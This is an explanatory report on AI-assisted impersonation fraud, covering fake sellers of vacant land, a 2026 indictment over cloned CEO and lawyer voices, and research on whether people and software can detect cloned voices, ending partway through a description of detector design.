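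Walker reports in *‘I don’t think any property is safe’*, for the television station WSVN, that someone asked Josh Mor, a broker, to sell the lot. Mor suggested a call, but the seller said she was deaf and wanted to text. He asked for two identity documents and found that they matched the property records. He listed the land for $60,000. His son, Udi Levi, a first-time buyer, offered $52,000 in cash, and the seller accepted.

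Lauren Albrecht, the president of Florida Title & Trust, was suspicious of the seller before the video call. According to NBC Miami's *‘It is not real’*, the seller's driving licence was from West Virginia, but the tax bills for the lot had gone to Nassau, in the Bahamas, since 1978. When Albrecht asked for "proof of life", she was told that the owner was hard of hearing. A few days later, she received an unexpected email saying that the seller was ready for a video call.

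The call showed a woman sitting in a room, looking straight at the camera. She looked like the person in the photos on the documents. WSVN reported that Mor asked her to raise her right hand, while NBC Miami reported that Albrecht did; perhaps both asked. The woman didn't react. Albrecht told NBC Miami that after the second pause she realised this was "100% a video playing on a loop". Albrecht never heard from the supposed seller again. The real owner had died, a niece was paying the taxes, and the land was not for sale.

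### Whose face it was, and whether it was live

A reverse image search matched the photo on the seller's identification to a missing Californian. Matter (2024), in *‘It shocked me’*, names her as Margrit Pritchard, who disappeared in May 2018. The impostor was using her face with the owner's name. Nobody involved in the sale had met the owner, so any face that matched the forged documents would do. The impostor also claimed to be deaf, and so didn't need a voice.

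Later accounts made the technology sound more advanced. Sarah Frano, a fraud specialist at the title insurer First American, thinks the criminals "likely used" face-swapping (*First American's Sarah Frano on AI-Driven Fraud*). *Deed Fraud Study Final Report* (Jones, Raymond and colleagues, 2025), a study for Virginia's legislature, describes the call as an online notarisation, although the local reports describe only an identity check. *AI, Deepfakes and the New Face of Fraud in Real Estate* (2025), an article from the American Land Title Association (ALTA), describes the case twice in different words, so a reader could easily mistake it for two cases.

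Albrecht's description fits a replayed clip much better than a live face swap, because the person behind a swap could have raised a hand. AI may still have produced the clip, since Matter reports that the scammer made it from Pritchard's photo. But none of the local reports mentions a forensic examination, so the evidence for a replay is stronger than the evidence for AI.

### How to sell land that belongs to someone else

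Jones and colleagues describe several versions of the fraud. A typical one goes like this:

1. The criminal uses public records to find a vacant lot with no mortgage and to learn who owns it.
2. Posing as the owner, the criminal contacts an estate agent, often only by text or email, and offers a low price for a quick cash sale.
3. The agent or title company asks for identification and receives forged documents in the owner's name.
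4. The title company searches the property records and finds nothing wrong, because the person named as the seller really does own the land.
5. Someone signs a deed in the owner's name. The criminal deceives a notary, the official who confirms a signer's identity and witnesses the signature, or uses a forged or stolen notary's seal.
6. The title company pays the impostor and the county records the deed. Virginia's court clerks must record a deed that appears complete, even if they suspect forgery.

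Vacant land suits this fraud because nobody lives there to notice a "for sale" sign or a surveyor, and the owner often lives far away. If the land has no mortgage, no lender has to confirm a payoff figure or be paid from the proceeds. Vacant land made up 62% of the title fraud cases in a 2025 survey by the National Association of Realtors, compared with 12% for owner-occupied homes, according to the property news service Inman (2026).

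Fraudsters also target occupied houses. A quarter of the title professionals in ALTA's 2026 survey named primary residences as a target, up 13 percentage points from 2024 (Baynes, 2026, *Seller impersonation fraud attempts have more than doubled since 2024*).

### Two victims instead of one

Seller impersonation can harm both the buyer and the true owner, whereas diverting a buyer's closing wire takes money without putting ownership of the house in doubt. The buyer pays an impostor for a forged deed, which doesn't normally transfer ownership. The true owner finds a stranger's name in the public record and may have to go to court to remove it. Owners often spend $50,000 to $150,000 on legal fees to do this, according to *Real estate deed theft is surging* (Randall, 2026).

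Owners can also take much longer to discover the fraud. Prosecutors have charged three men over a scheme involving land in four states, including a 1.84-acre lot in Concord, Massachusetts, that sold for about $525,000, roughly half its value. The lot's owners lived in another state and found out months after the closing, when construction had already begun. By then, FinCEN's 72-hour window had long passed. Proof's *Fake IDs, Fake Deeds, and $1.5M in Stolen Land* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells identity checks, retells the case from Boston.com's reporting.

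The buyer's loss can also grow after the closing. Levi would have paid $52,000 for the Florida lot, but Albrecht told Matter that a building investment of about $250,000 was at risk.

A standard owner's title insurance policy covers forgery, according to Best Law Firms' *Reducing Seller Impersonation Fraud*, so it can shift the buyer's loss to the insurer. In ALTA's *Seller Impersonation Fraud Study* (2026), one in four firms that had seen an attempt reported a paid claim. Half of the firms that disclosed their average cost put it above $100,000.

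### Signing a deed by video

Albrecht's call was an informal check. In remote online notarisation, the signer appears before a notary by video call instead of in person. Mortgage Professional America's *Remote closings are increasing, but fraud risks are following close behind* reports that the practice is legal in 45 states and Washington DC, by the Mortgage Bankers Association's count.

If the notary doesn't know the signer, the signer must usually pass several checks. The National Notary Association's *Digitally Disguised* (2024) describes how they work. Synthetic video affects each check differently.

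To check a signer's identity, a company draws up questions from credit files and public records, such as which of five addresses the signer has never had. Most states require four correct answers out of five within two minutes. A fraudster using a fake face still has to answer correctly, but stolen data can help, and Jones and colleagues note that such data has been on sale for years. Even so, 86% of the professionals in ALTA's 2026 survey cited these questions as a tool against fraud, up 24 percentage points from 2024.

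For the document scan, the signer photographs both sides of a driving licence or passport, and software looks for signs of forgery. Synthetic video doesn't affect this check directly, but AI image tools make forged documents more convincing, and a remote notary can't inspect the document by hand.

Face-matching software compares the signer's face with the photo on the document. It may also run a "liveness" test, meant to establish that a living person is in front of the camera. A fraudster can attack this check with synthetic video of a face that matches the document. But a match shows only that the face and the document agree, and both can be false. In Concord, the forged documents allegedly combined the owners' names with a stranger's photo.

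The notary watches and talks to the signer, and the platform records the session. A convincing fake can still deceive the notary, but the recording gives investigators something to examine. In one fraudulent signing, the recording showed that the notary hadn't examined the identity documents properly and had let a second person help with the questions. Her settlement and legal fees came to $75,000, according to the National Notary Association's *Refinance Fraud* (2026). The impostor relied on her carelessness, and the account doesn't mention synthetic video.

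### Attempts reported in 2025 and 2026

In mid-2024, the National Notary Association knew of no deepfake attempt in an actual remote notarisation. Companies have since reported some. Proof says it stopped one around April 2026, when someone used AI to impersonate the owner of vacant land in Maryland during a live session. The sale was worth roughly $100,000, according to *‘An endless battle’*, an article from the trade publication HousingWire reposted by JBizNews.

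Brian Maughan, an executive at the title insurer Fidelity National Financial, told Inman about another video call. Two signers presented identity documents that passed the automated checks. When one of them stood up, the image distorted. An employee asked them to put their hands in front of their faces, take off their glasses and stand, and the image kept distorting. Inman calls this a composite of similar recent transactions, so nobody can check it as a single event. Both accounts come from companies that benefit when customers worry about deepfakes.

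ALTA's surveys cover seller impersonation more broadly and don't count deepfakes. In the 2026 survey, 59% of firms reported at least one seller impersonation attempt in the previous calendar year, up from 28% in the 2024 survey. The share reporting an attempt in the previous month rose from 19% to 45%. These increases are large, but a change in who replied could explain part of them, since the earlier survey had 783 responses and the later one had 245.

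Nearly 60% of the respondents called deepfake technology at least somewhat common, but Baynes notes that the survey didn't track how often they encountered it. Randall describes deepfakes as a tactic "now reported by nearly six in 10 title firms", which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. Maughan himself told Inman that deed fraud affects a very small percentage of the roughly four million American home sales a year.

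### What a raised hand can prove

The request in Hallandale Beach exposed the fraud because a recorded clip can't respond. But the seller was supposed to be deaf, and Mor's request began "If you can hear us", so a deaf woman might have sat just as still. Albrecht's impression that the footage was repeating was better evidence than the missing gesture. She worried that other title companies would have accepted the excuse about hearing, seen a similar face and proceeded.

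A live face swap is harder to catch because the real person behind it can follow instructions. The employee has to look for flaws in the picture instead of a failure to respond. Some current systems still have such flaws. In a demonstration for HousingWire, Kurt Ernst, a product manager at Proof, wore a false face made with commercial software, and it warped when his hand crossed it. Proof's own detection software flagged the video within seconds.

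This evidence supports asking callers to move, but neither Maughan nor Proof reports how often impostors pass the test or how often honest sellers with poor connections fail it. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a convincing face swap would look like an ordinary closing. Jones and colleagues already describe live face swaps that speak and move naturally. A smooth image is therefore a poor reason to go ahead with a sale, and will become a worse one as the software improves, though an image that breaks apart is still a good reason to stop.

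Better detection of synthetic video wouldn't solve the whole problem, either. An accomplice with a forged licence can show his own face on camera while posing as the owner, and he can pass every movement test because he is a living person. The National Notary Association calls a physical meeting the "fail-safe" answer to deepfakes. Meeting in person removes the video, but the association also acknowledges that impostors have long deceived notaries face to face.

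### Finding the real owner

Maughan's second example involved no video. A criminal offered a vacant lot in Arizona to a local agent, who had no reason to be suspicious. The title company compared the seller's contact details with addresses, phone numbers and emails from other sources, a check that is unaffected by how convincing a fake face is. The details didn't match, so the company tracked down the actual owner, who lived in another state and didn't know the land was for sale.

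A home visit also exposed an impostor in Charlotte, North Carolina. The impostor had the owner's personal information and tried to borrow about $450,000 against the paid-off house. A lawyer and a paralegal went to the house to verify the borrower's identity and found the real owner, the National Notary Association reports.

Mor also consulted the public records and was reassured, but a forged licence will match a record if the criminal copied the owner's details from it. Albrecht learned more from the Nassau tax address because it conflicted with the seller's story. The best use of such an address is to contact the owner there. Jones and colleagues recommend that estate agents write to the owner's recorded address, and Best Law Firms says most title insurers already require a confirmation letter for sales of vacant land. In ALTA's survey, 90% of respondents cited contacting the seller as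 a defence, but this works only if the contact details come from somewhere other than the seller.

Letters are slow, and some recorded addresses are out of date. Jones and colleagues also suggest that public records should show the date of every change to an owner's address, which would make a suspiciously recent change easier to spot. In the Hallandale Beach case, a letter to Nassau might have reached the niece who was paying the taxes, or it might have gone unanswered. An unanswered letter is a reason to delay the closing until someone finds the owner or the owner's heirs, though it doesn't prove fraud. The title company would still have to verify where to send the proceeds.

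## The $129 million indictment of 2026: imitated executives and lawyers

In a case announced on November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York say Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan, Guy Sheetrit and others took about $129 million from companies by impersonating executives and lawyers. Someone posing as a chief executive allegedly asked an employee for help with a secret deal, then someone posing as a lawyer on the deal confirmed it and gave the wire instructions. The second impostor thus backed up the first one's story, whereas the impostor in Hallandale Beach had only forged documents as support.

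The charges are unproven, and the account below of the three men's conduct is the prosecution's. The men were arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and extradition requests are pending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026) reports that Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges, but gives no source.

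Each man faces seven counts of wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and related conspiracies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), an article from a website that covers AI incidents. Soall allegedly played most of the British lawyers, while Hazan and Sheetrit allegedly laundered the proceeds. Prosecutors say Hazan boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. If the boast was true, most of that money came from outside this case, which involves $129 million.

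### From the email to the wire

*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes from one of the group's emails, which is reproduced in the indictment. On October 8, 2024, someone posing as the chief executive of a large New York investment bank wrote to one of its employees, "We need to loop you into a deal we've been working on." The sender used an e-signature platform, included a nondisclosure agreement, and asked the employee to phone a named outside lawyer to arrange a "compliance call" for the same day. If the group used a genuine signature service, the employee, unlike the VanDoeselaars, had no misspelled address to notice.

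The group usually approached accounting employees who could approve a large wire. After the email, the impostors called by phone or video, using AI to copy the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. An accountant may well know how the head of the company sounds, so a cloned voice could make the call more convincing. The false executive then sent the employee to the false lawyer, who eventually explained where to wire the money.

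The group generally impersonated real lawyers at real firms, often among the 50 largest in the world. An employee who looked up the name would probably have found a photograph, a biography and a respectable firm. The search would have confirmed that the lawyer existed, but not that the lawyer was the person on the phone.

It is less clear how much AI the group needed to impersonate the lawyers. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the group used it to look and sound like the lawyers too, but the most specific evidence about these calls is a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" that Soall allegedly kept. If the employee had never spoken to the real lawyer, a confident caller with a script could have fooled them without a cloned voice.

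The Justice Department calls the technology "super intelligence", while the indictment calls it artificial intelligence, according to Brinsa. The department's announcement doesn't name any product or explain how the imitation worked, so the term "super intelligence" isn't evidence that the group had anything better than the cloning software already available to other criminals.

### Why the false lawyer matters

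The employee has only one source when the person who made the request also chose the lawyer who would confirm it, even if the lawyer seems to be a second source because he already knows about the deal. Agreement between two people is good evidence when each could have contradicted the other, but here the second person's job was to agree with the first.

The lawyer also supplied a reason not to ask anyone else. In a passage of the script that Brinsa quotes, the lawyer says that the company being acquired is publicly listed, which makes confidentiality a legal matter, and adds pressure by warning about insider trading. If a careful employee asked whether any colleague had signed the same agreement, the lawyer was to answer "not yet" and add that the chief executive had expected the question.

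The answer was clever because it made an ordinary precaution look like a breach of the agreement. Real acquisitions involve secrecy, and staff who gossip about them can get into serious trouble. Heaton argues that a script built around secrecy is meant to get past a second approver. A real chief executive can tell that approver about the deal. Heaton recommends a written rule that no deal is too confidential for the normal payment checks.

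### The known losses

Prosecutors say the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) gives the amounts for six victims.

| Alleged victim | Amount |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
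| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

Bot Mutiny puts the six victims' combined losses at about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged $129 million. There is no public breakdown of the remaining $97 million. The six victims lost an average of $5.3 million each, more than 40 times the average loss per business email compromise (BEC) complaint to the FBI in 2025.

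The Associated Press reports that the group targeted thousands of companies. If the unnamed victims lost about as much as the six listed ones, there were roughly two dozen victims, and the scheme failed about 99% of the time. This is a rough guess, since prosecutors may have picked out the largest losses, and a "target" may be a company that ignored one email. Still, it suggests that a gang could make a fortune even though most companies didn't fall for the fraud.

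British figures also suggest that this kind of fraud is rare but expensive. Heaton cites data from the banking trade body UK Finance showing that losses to "CEO fraud" more than doubled to £3.3 million in the first half of 2026. CEO fraud had the highest average loss of any scam type, but it made up only about 1% of the £316 million that victims lost by sending payments themselves. Invoice and mandate fraud, in which a criminal convinces the payer that a supplier's bank details have changed, is closer to a diverted closing payment and cost £18.7 million.

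*Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme* (Li, 2026) reports that money from the alleged scheme went to accounts in at least nine countries, including Portugal, Singapore, Slovakia and China, and then into cryptocurrency. The property wires that FinCEN studied mostly went to American accounts first. A foreign account may be harder to freeze, but it should also look stranger to whoever reviews the payment. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention whether anyone recovered any money.

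### Two banks, a month apart

The employee at the New York investment bank believed the story and authorised a wire of about $2.85 million. The bank's back-office staff, who process payments that others have ordered, stopped it, at the last moment according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026). About a month later, the bank in Rhode Island lost $2.68 million to the same approach.

The public record doesn't support the conclusion that New York had a second check and Rhode Island didn't. According to Brinsa, the indictment covers the back office's intervention in half a sentence and doesn't explain what prompted it. Perhaps someone noticed an unfamiliar account, looked for the deal and found no file, or phoned the real chief executive. Each would suggest a different lesson for other firms.

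No published source describes the Rhode Island bank's controls either. A bank would normally want more than one person involved in a payment of that size, so a second employee may have reviewed the wire and let it through. The comparison shows only that in New York, deceiving the person on the call wasn't enough, because someone who hadn't been on the call could still stop the payment.

### What a second approver can catch

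A second approver is useful to the extent that they rely on different information. If an employee and a reviewing colleague each approve one false request in five, and they judge requests independently, both will approve one in 25. If the colleague only checks that the employee has signed, the rate stays at one in five.

In practice, the result is usually somewhere between these two. The reviewer hasn't heard the cloned voice or spent an afternoon feeling flattered to be trusted with a secret, and has less reason to fear disappointing the chief executive. But the reviewer may ask the employee what the payment is for, and the employee will sincerely answer that the chief executive and outside counsel have both confirmed it. The reviewer then hears the fraudsters' story from a trusted colleague, which may make it more persuasive.

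The alleged scheme was vulnerable to checking because the acquisition did not exist. Anyone who looked for a contract, a budget or a colleague working on it would have found nothing. The script included an explanation for why they might find nothing, which discouraged them from looking.

Criminals who learn who the second approver is can deceive that person too, by sending the same nondisclosure agreement and arranging another call. This doubles the work and the risk of exposure, but some groups would presumably try it for several million dollars. A second approver who contacts the chief executive through the company's own directory is much harder to fool than one who waits to be contacted.

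### The Hong Kong video conference

An earlier case shows how impostors can make several people seem to vouch for a payment. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues removed the doubt. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts in Hong Kong.

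The best official evidence is that the criminals prepared the participants beforehand, although people often cite this as a live deepfake. Baron Chan, an acting senior superintendent in the Hong Kong police, told reporters in February 2024 that he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add false voices. He presented this as what the police believed, not as the result of a published forensic examination. Police also said that the participants asked the employee to introduce himself and gave him orders, but didn't really interact with him, and that the meeting ended abruptly.

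The fraud therefore resembles the looped clip in Hallandale Beach more than a live face swap. A question about a shared project would probably have exposed it. But a junior employee expects to listen in a meeting with senior managers, and the format gave him few chances to speak.

Like the false lawyer's confirmation, the conference gave the employee no independent check, because one group of criminals had produced all the colleagues he saw agree. He discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office afterwards. With 15 transfers, anyone reviewing the payments had up to 15 chances to ask what they were for. Public accounts don't explain whether anybody else at Arup had to approve them.

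### How this would work at a closing

A false lawyer fits well into a property sale. Where lawyers handle closings, buyers expect them to send wire instructions, and Heaton lists property purchases among the occasions when solicitors do move clients' money. Buyers may also meet their lawyer through an agent or lender, so a criminal posing as the agent could introduce a false lawyer without doing anything unusual. A buyer who searched for the name would find a real member of the profession.

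Fraudsters can also use deadlines to pressure home buyers. In the corporate scheme, they had to create a reason to act that day, but a home purchase already has a closing date.

Secrecy is harder to transfer to an ordinary house sale, which involves agents, lenders and often relatives. A lawyer who forbade the buyer to discuss the sale with any of them would sound odd. Secrecy would seem more plausible to a company buying land through a confidential deal, or to a bookkeeper at a title company who gets a call from the "owner" about a private acquisition. Either could receive almost the same script that Soall allegedly used.

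The biggest difference is that a closing payment is usually for a real transaction. The New York back office could have discovered that there was no acquisition, but a second approver at a title company who checks a mortgage payoff will find a real sale, a real lender, and the correct amount and date, with only the account number false. Two careful employees can both check the wire against the file and approve it, because the file contains the false instructions. A second approver catches this fraud only by checking the account with the lender, using contact details that didn't come with the instructions.

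A title company can use that check because it makes such payments every week and can assign a colleague to review them. A household pays once and has no staff to review the payment. A spouse or partner doesn't fill that role, since couples tend to read the same email and worry about the same deadline. The VanDoeselaars, the Brocks and the Myerses were all couples, and the closest they had to a second approver was the bank that sent the wire. The Myerses ordered their wire in person at a branch, and the money still left their account.

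## Listening experiments: can people recognise a cloned voice?

When someone phones about a payment, a household with no second approver may have only the voice to go on. The person who answers could ask whether the voice is machine-generated, or whether it belongs to the person the caller claims to be. Brian VanDoeselaar had reason to ask only the second question, because he knew how his loan officer sounded and nothing had made him think about machines. The answers can also differ, since a clone may sound slightly odd and still pass for a friend with a cold. Most experiments test only whether listeners can tell that a voice is machine-generated.

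### Clones of 220 speakers

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) put the two questions to separate groups. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using each speaker's responses to just two prompts. The test clips averaged 5.4 seconds.

In the identity test, 304 people heard two clips in a row, with different words, and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one speaker, and 11% when a speaker was paired with the most similar voice among the others.

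The gap between 11% and 83% roughly measures how much cloning improves an ordinary impostor's chances, but it probably overstates the advantage on a real call. These listeners had heard the first voice seconds earlier, while Brian had to compare his caller with a memory. Someone with only a vague memory of a voice would also be fooled by more human impostors.

In the other test, 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, even though they had heard labelled examples of both beforehand. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. The 2024 preprint of *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* discloses that ElevenLabs gave the researchers access to its service, that a gift from YouTube helped to fund the work, and that Farid co-founded a company that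 develops detection tools.

### Sensitivity and bias

Catching 61% of clones means little on its own, because someone who calls every voice fake will catch all of them. Psychologists therefore separate sensitivity, which is how well a listener tells the two kinds of voice apart, from bias, which is a leaning towards one answer. They start from two rates. A "hit" is a fake voice that the listener calls fake, and a "false alarm" is a real voice that the listener calls fake. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

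d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations.

A listener with 60% hits and 40% false alarms has a d′ of z(0.60) − z(0.40), or about 0.25 − (−0.25) = 0.5. This is a weak score, since guessing gives 0 and a listener who correctly identifies 84% of each kind of voice scores about 2.

Suppose this listener reads a warning about voice cloning and starts calling more voices fake, until the hit rate reaches 80%. If the listener is no better than before at telling cloned voices from real ones, d′ stays at 0.5 and false alarms also rise, so that the listener calls about 63% of real voices fake.

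People may be growing more likely to mistake real voices for fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game with speech from 138 voice systems. Players caught almost the same share of fakes as in a similar game in 2021, but accuracy on real voices fell from 73% to 64%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more sceptical and are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech.

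The d′ formula suggests that people have also become less able to tell real voices from fakes. Extra suspicion alone should have raised the share of fakes caught to about 80%, but it fell to 71%. The comparison is rough because the two games used different recordings and both showed the hardest fakes more often. Players in the newer game caught only 61% of fakes from commercial systems, the same rate Barrington and colleagues found.

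Listeners did worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty British listeners judged 62% of real voices and 58% of clones to be human. Another 50 heard the same real recordings mixed with generic AI voices, which don't copy anyone in particular. They were much better at telling the two apart, and judged 81% of the real voices to be human. So whether people believe a real voice is human depends partly on the other voices they hear.

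| Experiment | Fakes caught | Real voices called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online game, 2021 | 73% | 27% | 1.2 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 71% | 36% | 0.9 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 61% | 33% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 38% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic AI voices | 59% | 19% | 1.3 |

The first three d′ values were calculated from group averages, while Lavan and colleagues averaged individual listeners' scores. Their clones may have been harder to spot because the team removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from every clip, real or artificial. Six recordings in Barrington's test were identified correctly by everyone who heard them. All six were real and contained mouth clicks, "ums" and audible background noise.

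### Identical scam scripts

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 Americans could tell human voices from AI voices in the openings of scam calls. The four scripts were about a bank account, a tax problem, a lottery and a game-show prize. The 16 clips, each 10 to 15 seconds long, included calm and urgent versions of each script in the voices of two American men and two commercial AI voices. Participants judged every clip as "human", "AI" or "unsure" and could replay each one once.

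The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, which the paper describes as below chance, but the d′ of about zero is a better summary of their performance. The researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so 50% is not a fair benchmark. Someone who answered "unsure" on a quarter of the clips and tossed a coin for the rest would also score 37.5% on average. The clip-by-clip results imply between 38 and 73 "unsure" answers out of 352, so listeners were right 42% to 47% of the time when they chose human or AI. That is slightly worse than guessing, but with only four voices in the test, an unusually stiff human reader or a lively AI voice could account for it.

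The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Nearly half of the participants (47%) felt "very confident" about at least five clips. Nine of the 22 had taken some cybersecurity training, and those nine averaged 6.4 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

Listeners explained that they took pauses, stumbles, breathing and filler words as signs of a human, and many said the same of emotion and a changing pace. They thought flat or overly smooth voices were AI. Some instead assumed that a bank would use an automated caller. The "ums" couldn't have helped them tell human from AI, because the researchers had scripted the same ones for both. A stumble may still be a weak sign of a real person in everyday recordings, but a criminal can also write "um" into a cloned voice's script.

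This experiment used generic voices, so it doesn't show whether anyone would mistake a clone for a person they know. The clips also stopped before a victim would start asking questions.

### Practice and training

People improve a little with practice. In Müller and Choong's game, which revealed the answer after every clip, accuracy was 67% in a player's first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds. Some of the gain may come from weaker players giving up.

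Labelled examples seem to help less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested 30 Mandarin speakers before and after they heard 12 minutes of recordings marked "human" or "AI". For the better of two kinds of clone, d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.34, a change small enough to be due to chance. Listeners' bias did shift towards answering "AI", possibly just because they noticed that two thirds of the training recordings were artificial. Their brain activity also began to differ between human and artificial speech after the training, so longer or better designed practice might help more.

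Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, tested whether hearing examples of fake speech helped English and Mandarin speakers detect it. Sun and colleagues report in their survey that listeners caught about 73% of the fakes, and that the examples raised this only slightly. They also describe a short course that taught undergraduates to listen for specific cues, such as pitch, pauses and breath, and helped them with clips they had been unsure about.

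### How well the listener must know the voice

An older experiment is directly relevant to closings because it included voices that people had only just heard for the first time. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) describes a survey of 200 Americans who heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. In some pairs, one clip was a synthetic imitation.

| Listener's experience of the real voice | Rejected the imitation | Unsure | Accepted it |
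|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Had just heard 30 to 120 seconds | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Famous (Donald Trump or Michelle Obama) | 80% | 16% | 4% |

Up to two minutes of exposure to a voice made no visible difference to how well listeners could recognise a clone of it. Years of hearing Trump on television helped listeners recognise clones of his voice, but the software of the time was much cruder than today's, and his manner of speaking may be unusually hard to copy.

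Friends and relatives are harder to study, since researchers must clone the voices of people the listeners know. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated real and cloned samples of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same samples. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy than the recordings. People who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy, or about the same, and gave higher ratings to clones that sounded more like the original. This suggests that friends notice a poor copy. But the participants did not have to decide whether a caller was genuine, and friends might rate a very good copy as highly as the real voice.

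Knowing a voice for years also seems to differ in kind from hearing it briefly. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found that the brain represents personally familiar voices in finer detail than voices learned in a laboratory, which they link to long and varied exposure. A client who has only heard an escrow officer read out a list of documents knows much less about how that voice can vary than someone who has heard a sister whisper, shout and speak with a cold.

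### When nobody expects a fake

Almost all of these listeners knew that they were taking a test. In a Czech study, respondents instead believed they were helping to test how user-friendly voice messages were, and the researchers sent them a deepfake during the exchange (Prudký and Firc, 2023). Nobody reacted to it, because they had no reason to listen for a fake. *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech in Ordinary Conversation* (Prudký, Firc and Malinka, 2023) reports that 83.9% could pick out the fake message once they knew the real purpose.

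*Hello, It's Me* comes closest to a live fraudulent call. Fourteen computer science students joined a Zoom call, with cameras off, for what they thought was a study of voice assistants. One interviewer spoke normally. The other played synthetic clips of their own voice, asked the students to open a website, and then asked for their student ID numbers. All 14 students opened the website and gave their ID numbers without hesitating.

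The voice was not very good, so the researchers told ten of the students that this interviewer was ill. The other four heard no excuse, and all four said afterwards that something had seemed "off", but none had spoken up during the call. One explained that commenting on the voice would have been "quite the insult". Several said that the real interviewer's presence had reassured them, much as the false lawyer's presence was meant to reassure employees in the alleged $129 million fraud. How well the students had known the interviewers' voices made no obvious difference. The sample was small. A buyer might also be more careful, because a down payment is worth far more than a student number.

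A general warning may not be enough to restore people's attention. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of 20 recordings that sounded artificial. Some first read that a malicious group was targeting their platform's users, while others read that they were evaluating a promising technology. The warning had no overall effect on accuracy. Listeners scored below chance on fully synthetic speech, but the scoring was harsh, since someone who marked two seconds of a ten-second fake got credit for only about a fifth of it.

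### A buyer who has spoken to the escrow officer twice

No experiment has tested a buyer in this position. Two short phone calls a week or more ago probably give her less to go on than the survey's listeners had, since they heard the real voice minutes before the imitation. She would also be thinking about the money. Both differences should make a fake harder to notice, but she could ask questions, which nobody judging a recorded clip could do.

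Most of the test clips were much clearer than a phone call, so the results may not apply to calls. A poor line might hide the flaws in a clone or make a genuine caller sound artificial. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* describes a test of this, with 201 recordings divided equally between telephone, internet and studio quality.

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a caller talking with open-ended questions, because their listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 people, length and lack of a script were each associated with better accuracy when analysed separately. Neither effect was statistically significant when the researchers analysed both together, probably because longer clips still tended to be unscripted. The advice should work against a recorded message. But an impostor using live voice conversion supplies natural pauses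 and stumbles himself, so a longer chat could make him more convincing. A question about the closing file might expose him, unless he has read the buyer's email.

Even a buyer who listened carefully would learn little from the voice. Suppose one call in 1,000 about a closing is a clone, and she has the 60% hit rate and 40% false-alarm rate from the earlier example. If the caller sounds genuine to her, the chance that the call is a clone falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,500. If the caller sounds fake, it rises to about 1 in 670. A request to send the money to a different account should worry her far more than anything she hears in the voice.

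## Detector benchmarks: can software recognise a cloned voice?

Software can check a call for traces of synthesis that people don't hear. On short recorded clips, the best detectors of 2026 make almost no mistakes, while listeners misjudged a third or more of such clips. Detection would be harder in a property closing because the phone audio is compressed, the voice generator may be one the detector wasn't trained on, and nearly all the calls would be genuine.

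### From sound to score

King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, divides every current detector into two parts: one turns sound into numbers ("features"), and the other uses the numbers to classify the speech as real or synthetic. *Teffic-Audio* (Amphion Team, 2026) describes a fairly simple example. Once an operator adds a threshold, it works like this:

1. An encoder, a neural network with earlier training on ordinary speech, converts each short slice of the recording into a list of numbers.
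2. A pooling step combines the slices into one summary of the clip, based on the average of those numbers and how much they vary.
3. A classifier turns the summary into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the speech is synthetic.
4. The detector raises an alert if the score is above the threshold.

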